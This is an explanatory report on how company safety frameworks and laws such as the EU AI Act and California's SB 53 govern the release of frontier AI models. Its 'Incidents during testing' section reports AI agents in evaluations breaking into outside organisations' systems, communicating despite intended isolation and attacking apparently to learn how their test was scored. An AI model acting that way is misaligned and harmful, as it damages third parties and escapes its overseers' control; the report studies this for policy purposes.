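# How government rules and company safety frameworks shape the release of frontier AI models

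## Company safety frameworks and the laws that now refer to them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. They write text and software, answer questions in most fields, and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train them are called frontier developers.

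Some of the abilities that make a frontier model useful also make it dangerous. A model that can find security flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and one that helps a biologist rescue a failed experiment may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. For each new model, the developer therefore has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections.

For years, developers decided on the release of frontier models largely under their own rules. They began publishing those rules in 2023, in documents now generally called safety frameworks. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have made such frameworks subject to law, and the US federal government has added voluntary testing, export controls and draft bills.

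### How a developer decides on a release

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards each one requires, and who decides on release. Its core is a conditional promise, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe as an "if-then" relationship: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, the company has promised not to release it without protections that keep users from getting that help.

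A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the promise. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who stole them could run the model without the company's controls.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff first run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest it has. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the results as a lower bound because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then reviews the results. It can decide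 whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and give evidence that the safeguard works. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. At release, the company publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

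OpenAI took its GPT-6 Astra model through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. In later tests against a hardened web browser, the model found unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections. Astra now refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors could stop the model's unauthorised actions, and only a small group of testers would at first get access to its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI judged these protections sufficient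 and released the model two days later, together with a public *Safety overview* (2026).

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and the company expected to update the document before it had such a model. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still described revising the framework as future work. Two weeks later it found Astra's safeguards good enough, having worked out the requirement and judged its own compliance in the same few weeks. The delay was real and the judgement may well have been sound, but an outsider could not have looked up the Critical standard in the framework beforehand.

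Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the same pattern, though the details differ. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, in addition to the system cards that come with releases. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and according to Google DeepMind (2025), its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked"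 levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment before a model becomes critically dangerous, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary of the change.

| Framework and current version | Capability thresholds | What reaching a threshold sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work; automation of research | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, beside more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
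| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Critical capability levels, with tracked levels below them in certain domains | Early assessment and mitigation at a tracked level; the most rigorous governance and mitigation at a critical one |

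Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Tests alone cannot establish either condition. In February 2026, under an earlier wording of the threshold, the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model fell short of it. But in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had met the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

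Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve company safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

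Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks by standards from industries with decades of practice, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural for so young a field. They also graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since. The point about discretion still holds, because if a company promises to act "as appropriate", outsiders cannot predict what it will do or show afterwards that it broke its promise.

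### From the first policies to "trust but verify"

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of capability levels and the protections required at each. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its first Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024.

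Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The pledge had no legal force, but it spread the practice of publishing frameworks. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored all date from around or after the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. All twelve contain provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, and eight set conditions for halting development.

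California tried to go further in the same year with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of their use in high-risk settings. He instead asked a group of academic experts for guidance, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

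Their central idea was "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management if they disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait, so a first law should above all produce evidence for later ones. The report is sympathetic to the approach, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was a leader of the California expert group.

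A more practical reason to want something firmer than a company's own document is that the company can rewrite it. In a small example from October 2024, Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushed tests are worse tests, is fair. The February 2026 rewrite made a larger change. Anthropic had earlier committed to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) introduced as a "voluntary framework", it separated the plans it expects to carry out regardless from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry, and it said it could not commit to the stricter measures on its own. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful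 ones set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and it remains free to pause in other cases. But if its argument about competitors is right, it supports rules that bind all developers.

### The instruments and their status

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, whom it calls providers, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risk, the EU's term for the large-scale harm such models could cause. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter submit a safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose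 models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) grew out of the expert report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and can be fined for violating it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed with SB 315. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired similar rules in both states.

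The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Congress has not passed, would put federal rules for frontier developers into statute.

| Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applicable since 2 August 2025 | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary |
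| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Signed, applicable from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026 | Signed, not yet applicable |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | In effect; testing is voluntary for developers |
| US House, FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | Proposed only |

Companies have responded to the laws with additional documents, mostly kept separate from their original frameworks. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Part of the reason is that the law and the companies define severe harm differently. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of mass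 casualties, or of more than one billion dollars in damage, arising in ways the statute lists. Anthropic's own policy uses the same phrase for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and OpenAI sets its threshold for severe economic harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can therefore be required to report to the state on risks much less severe than those it designed its own release decisions around.

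Under both SB 53 and the EU's Code, developers still write their own frameworks and run their own tests, and their executives still weigh the results. A statute could require developers to follow their frameworks, or to submit their evidence to an official before releasing a model. It could also forbid some releases outright, as SB 1047 would have done. What does current law add to release decisions that companies had reserved for themselves?

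## Which models are covered and what counts as a release

A law can affect a release decision only if it covers the model and applies before the developer has acted. The EU and California both define coverage mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both also tie many duties to the moment when the developer first makes the model available to others, though they define that moment differently. In July 2026, serious incidents unrelated to a release came to light.

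### Compute and revenue thresholds

The EU AI Act has two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The safety duties apply to the upper tier, models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. That figure was still in the law as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

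A provider may contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the Commission's view such a model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated.

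California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training that the developer applies to an existing model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework. A smaller developer only has to provide a short report with basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model without having to publish a framework, as long as its revenue had not passed $500 million.

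An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law. According to the statute, smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

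New York's legislature used a different measure in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. That version defined a "large developer" as one that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two laws. This definition would cover a developer that spends heavily on compute but has little revenue. However, New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill when signing it, so a different threshold may apply from January 2027.

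### Why the laws count operations

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous models directly. The trouble is that nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has trained and tested it, whereas a developer can calculate its compute in advance. The European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed they reach. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of their peak. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The run passes the EU's line before the end of its third day and California's after 29 days, and it reaches 3 × 10^26 operations after 87 days. A company that books so many chips for three months knows before it starts that both laws will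 apply.

For this reason, a provider's first duty under the EU rules can arise before training begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the model's total training compute to within 30% before the main training run. Similarly, when California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

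Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and the EU's threshold is out of date. In April, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Many of these will be far from the frontier. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

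Raising the threshold would remove models that do not belong in the upper tier, but it would not catch capable models that fall below it. A developer can make such a model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines let the developer exclude the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller one can have much of the same ability with only a fraction of the counted compute. If a company distils its own model, the Commission might treat the result as a later stage of the original, since it regards everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If another company distils it, the EU's main remedy is to designate the smaller model as upper-tier.

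California officials cannot designate which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

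### "Placing on the market" and "deploying"

The AI Act's main trigger is placing a model on the market, which Article 3 defines as first making it available on the Union market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include access through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), a download, a chatbot on a website, and a copy installed on one customer's own computers. A developer can therefore place a model on the market without a public launch.

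Article 3's definition of general-purpose models also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before that point. But under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large training run, and providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. The Commission seems to reconcile the two by looking at the developer's plans, since it expects notice from companies that are training, or planning to train, a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A developer that never meant to sell a model in the Union would not be its provider. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how early the duties begin.

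California's trigger is narrower in one respect, because SB 53 does not count sharing a model as deployment when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law otherwise defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company can therefore send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report. Without that exception, the reporting requirement would discourage the testing that companies are supposed to describe.

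The two systems also treat updates differently. In the EU, a provider places a model on the market once. Later versions normally count as the same model, and the provider must keep its assessment current. In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report for each new model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one. SB 53 does not define a substantial modification, but it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to publish a report.

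### A model released in stages

A hypothetical American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and intends to sell it worldwide. It uses the model internally, opens it to selected partners, sells access through an API, and finally publishes the weights.

| Step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission; continuous risk assessment begins | The developer must have a published framework and follow it |
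| Internal use | Unclear whether this alone counts as placing on the market | The framework must cover any decision to use the model extensively; the developer sends regular risk summaries to the state |
| Selected partners | Placing on the market, if a partner in the Union receives the model for commercial use | Deployment, with a transparency report, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
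| API | Placing on the market, if it has not already happened | A transparency report, if this is the first deployment or the model has changed substantially |
| Open weights | No second placing on the market; existing duties continue | Apparently no new report if the model is unchanged |

Internal use is the hardest step to classify in the EU. Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, supports coverage by treating a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three conditions for it. The use must not be essential to a product or service for third parties, it must not affect people's rights, and the model must not pose systemic risk. Our developer's model fails the third condition,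 so the exception does not apply even if the company uses the model only internally.

But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, which define placing on the market as supply on the Union market. A company that uses its model only in its California offices is not supplying it to anyone in Europe. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use, but finds the case for coverage more persuasive. The paper reads the Act's separate exemption for scientific research narrowly, so that a model used to develop commercial products would not qualify. It also suggests several links to the Union that might be enough for the Act to apply, such as staff there who use the system or receive its output.

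That argument has some force for a company with researchers in Paris or Dublin, but much less for one whose staff, computers and results all stay in the United States. The guidelines more clearly cover one kind of internal use, because they list using a model in internal processes that are essential to serving third parties as an example of placing it on the market. If the developer ran its European customer support on the unreleased model, it would probably have placed the model on the market without selling it to anyone.

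At the partner stage, the doubt shifts to California's law. If a bank tries the model on its own software for two months and sends the developer a report on the model's faults, it has both evaluated and used the model. SB 53's test depends on the primary purpose, but the law does not say whether the developer's purpose or the bank's decides. In the EU, the partners' location matters much more than their number. If all of them are outside the Union, the developer can delay placing the model on the Union market. If a partner then sells a product containing the model in the Union, the developer becomes the provider, unless it has clearly excluded that market. If it has, the partner takes on the provider's duties.

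Publishing the weights, the last step, is the only one the developer cannot reverse. It can close an API, but it cannot recall copied weights. Even so, publication adds few formal duties if the model was already on sale. The EU's guidelines call for fuller risk assessment before key decisions in a model's lifecycle, which surely include publishing the weights. Under the same guidelines, models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemptions available to other open-source models. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, so publishing the weights of an unchanged existing model does not trigger one.

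Once the weights are public, other companies can change the model, but the EU's rules rarely cover those that do. The guidelines generally treat such a company as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that means more than 10^26 operations, which almost no one likely to download the weights could manage. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article by lawyers in Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases where fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised data set) materially changed an open model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use, so a company that modifies a model with little compute appears to fall outside that law as well.

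### Incidents during testing

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

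On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's report of the disclosure, a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Singer and colleagues now count unauthorised access to outside databases among the frontier AI risks that were once hypothetical but have since been documented.

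In both cases, outsiders suffered the harm and no customer's use caused it. A rule that took effect only on release would not have protected Hugging Face. It also would not have covered the period before release, when a developer knows least about a new model and often tests it without the refusals that a released version would have.

SB 53 does apply to some of this activity. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. A large developer's framework must address the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records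 requests. The statute does not specify whether a test run counts as internal use, and a company could read the term as covering only ordinary work, such as writing code for its own products.

The duty to report incidents is harder to apply to the events of July. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company that caused none of these would qualify only if the model deceived its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded. A test of hacking ability is not obviously such an evaluation, so the Hugging Face case might depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls.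 Legislators deliberately narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

In the EU, the lifecycle duty covers testing more clearly, at least for a model already on the market. For a model still in development, the duty's scope depends on how a court would reconcile it with the exemption for testing in Article 2(8). The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as reportable incidents, and gives the theft or escape of a model's weights as an example. The wording may be broad enough to include a model's attack on somebody else's infrastructure, though that differs from the Commission's example.

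Extending these duties much further would have drawbacks. A public report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans to competitors and help thieves decide what to steal. In response to opposition to SB 53, California's legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public reports and made them confidential. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone much further by requiring developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to fully shut down a model before they started training it. The Future of Privacy Forum lists those requirements among the bill's most controversial. Internal use also has no clear starting point. Researchers run a model constantly while they are still training it, so a duty to report before each use would require them to report ordinary experiments.

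These objections apply to public disclosure and constant approvals. They are weaker against confidential summaries, which California already requires, or a duty to contain tests properly. A rule aimed at extensive internal use might not have covered the events of July either, because the agents were being tested, not doing the company's ordinary work. In both companies' cases, a model with strong hacking abilities had a route to other people's systems. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act bases its duties on that combination of ability and access.

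## When a company is legally bound by its own framework

Before 2026, a frontier developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large frontier developer for this under SB 53. The law requires each of these companies to write down how it will manage catastrophic risk and to follow what it wrote, but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

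### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Under a later section, the state can seek a penalty if a developer fails to comply with its own framework.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that two outside teams will try to break a new model's safeguards before every release. SB 53 doesn't otherwise require two teams, but once the framework includes that promise, the developer violates the law if it releases a model that only one team has tested. If the framework had promised "suitable outside testing" instead, the same release might have been lawful.

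The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Four directly concern release: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from testing against those thresholds, the review of tests and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use, and the use of third parties to check those tests and safeguards. The other six are the security of unreleased weights, risks from internal use, the response to safety incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the use of national and international standards and industry best practice.

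The legislature set no minimum for any of these. For instance, a developer must explain its approach to outside assessment, but the statute does not require a particular number of assessors or a particular finding. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to ensure safety.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it has followed its framework. The penalties apply only to large developers. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework on the same grounds. A company that sincerely misread its own rules might therefore escape liability for telling the public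 it had complied, but still be liable for not complying.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, so customers, rivals and campaign groups cannot sue for these penalties. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so if a company releases three models without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation or three. Large developers by definition have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

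### What the Code and consumer law add

Similarly, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework, apply it, keep it up to date, and give the AI Office access to it. Unlike SB 53, the Code also sets out what some of the company's rules must achieve, so a company could not comply merely by describing what it already does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists measures from the Code alongside eight companies' policies. Under these measures, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model according to whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation.

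The Code takes its force from the AI Act. A signatory that ignores its framework has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. If the Commission took action, it would be for a breach of the Act, and the company's failure to follow its framework would matter mainly as evidence of that breach.

American consumer law is a third route. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and California has similar laws. SB 53 leaves these laws in force, since its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A company that sold a model by advertising safeguards that did not exist could face a claim under these consumer laws, whichever document described the safeguards.

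Consumer law applies more easily to false claims about the present than to broken promises about the future, because a company may have meant a promise when it made it and changed its mind later. The claim must also matter to customers' decisions. A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests probably does, but it would be harder to show that buyers of a coding tool cared how the developer monitored the model in its own offices.

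### One company, several frameworks

SB 53 refers to a developer's framework as if there were only one, but Anthropic has two. On 19 December 2025, before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework as its binding document. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use this framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, an overview of its pledges, still made this distinction in the summer of 2026.

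OpenAI made the same split in May 2026, when it named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code. OpenAI's commitments are therefore spread across the voluntary Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, and apparently a fuller, unpublished EU document that the AI Office can read.

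| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | Framework under SB 53 and public summary under the Code |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Rule on release | At High, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm; the framework names the types of safeguard for each level | No deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures sufficiently minimise it |
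| Highest capability level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | No automatic halt |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Required for large-scale internal deployment at High in cybersecurity | No equivalent clause |
| Release by a less careful rival | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under set conditions | No equivalent clause |

OpenAI copied its definitions of dangerous cyber and biological capabilities from the Preparedness Framework into the Governance Framework almost word for word. For example, a Tier 3 cyber model in the Governance Framework, like a Critical one in the Preparedness Framework, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. But OpenAI did not copy most of the consequences. A Critical finding stops development under the Preparedness Framework, while under the Governance Framework OpenAI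 considers a Tier 3 finding when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Governance Framework does cover more kinds of risk than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and the new document brings back a version of it as harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Anthropic's compliance framework is also broader than its voluntary policy. In February 2026, the company dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations, as GovAI points out, but the compliance framework covers all of them. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes such weapons and certain autonomous cyberattacks, so a framework that ignored them would probably not comply.

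The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework binds OpenAI too. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The Act also directs courts to construe its provisions liberally. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on deployment.

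OpenAI has a good argument that only the document it has publicly named as its framework counts as one under the statute, which requires a developer to publish "a" framework. If every safety policy counted, each new policy would add legal risk, and companies would have a reason to publish fewer. A court would probably start from the named document.

Even then, the voluntary policy would have some legal weight, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said it had applied a safeguard from the Preparedness Framework when it had not, the statement could violate the ban. If it skipped the safeguard and made no claim about it, the Attorney General would have a much weaker case.

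### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) that this was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had reached the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyber tests: hacking competitions, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step attacks across a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to count as High, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the label as a precaution and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

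The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without the protections against misalignment that its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These protections are meant to catch a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had not yet published the Governance Framework, and the group treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding.

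OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The accusation arose from a public release, but selling the model to customers without these safeguards would not in itself breach this clause. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would need evidence of how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model.

OpenAI said the clause did not apply because the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. A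 spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53.

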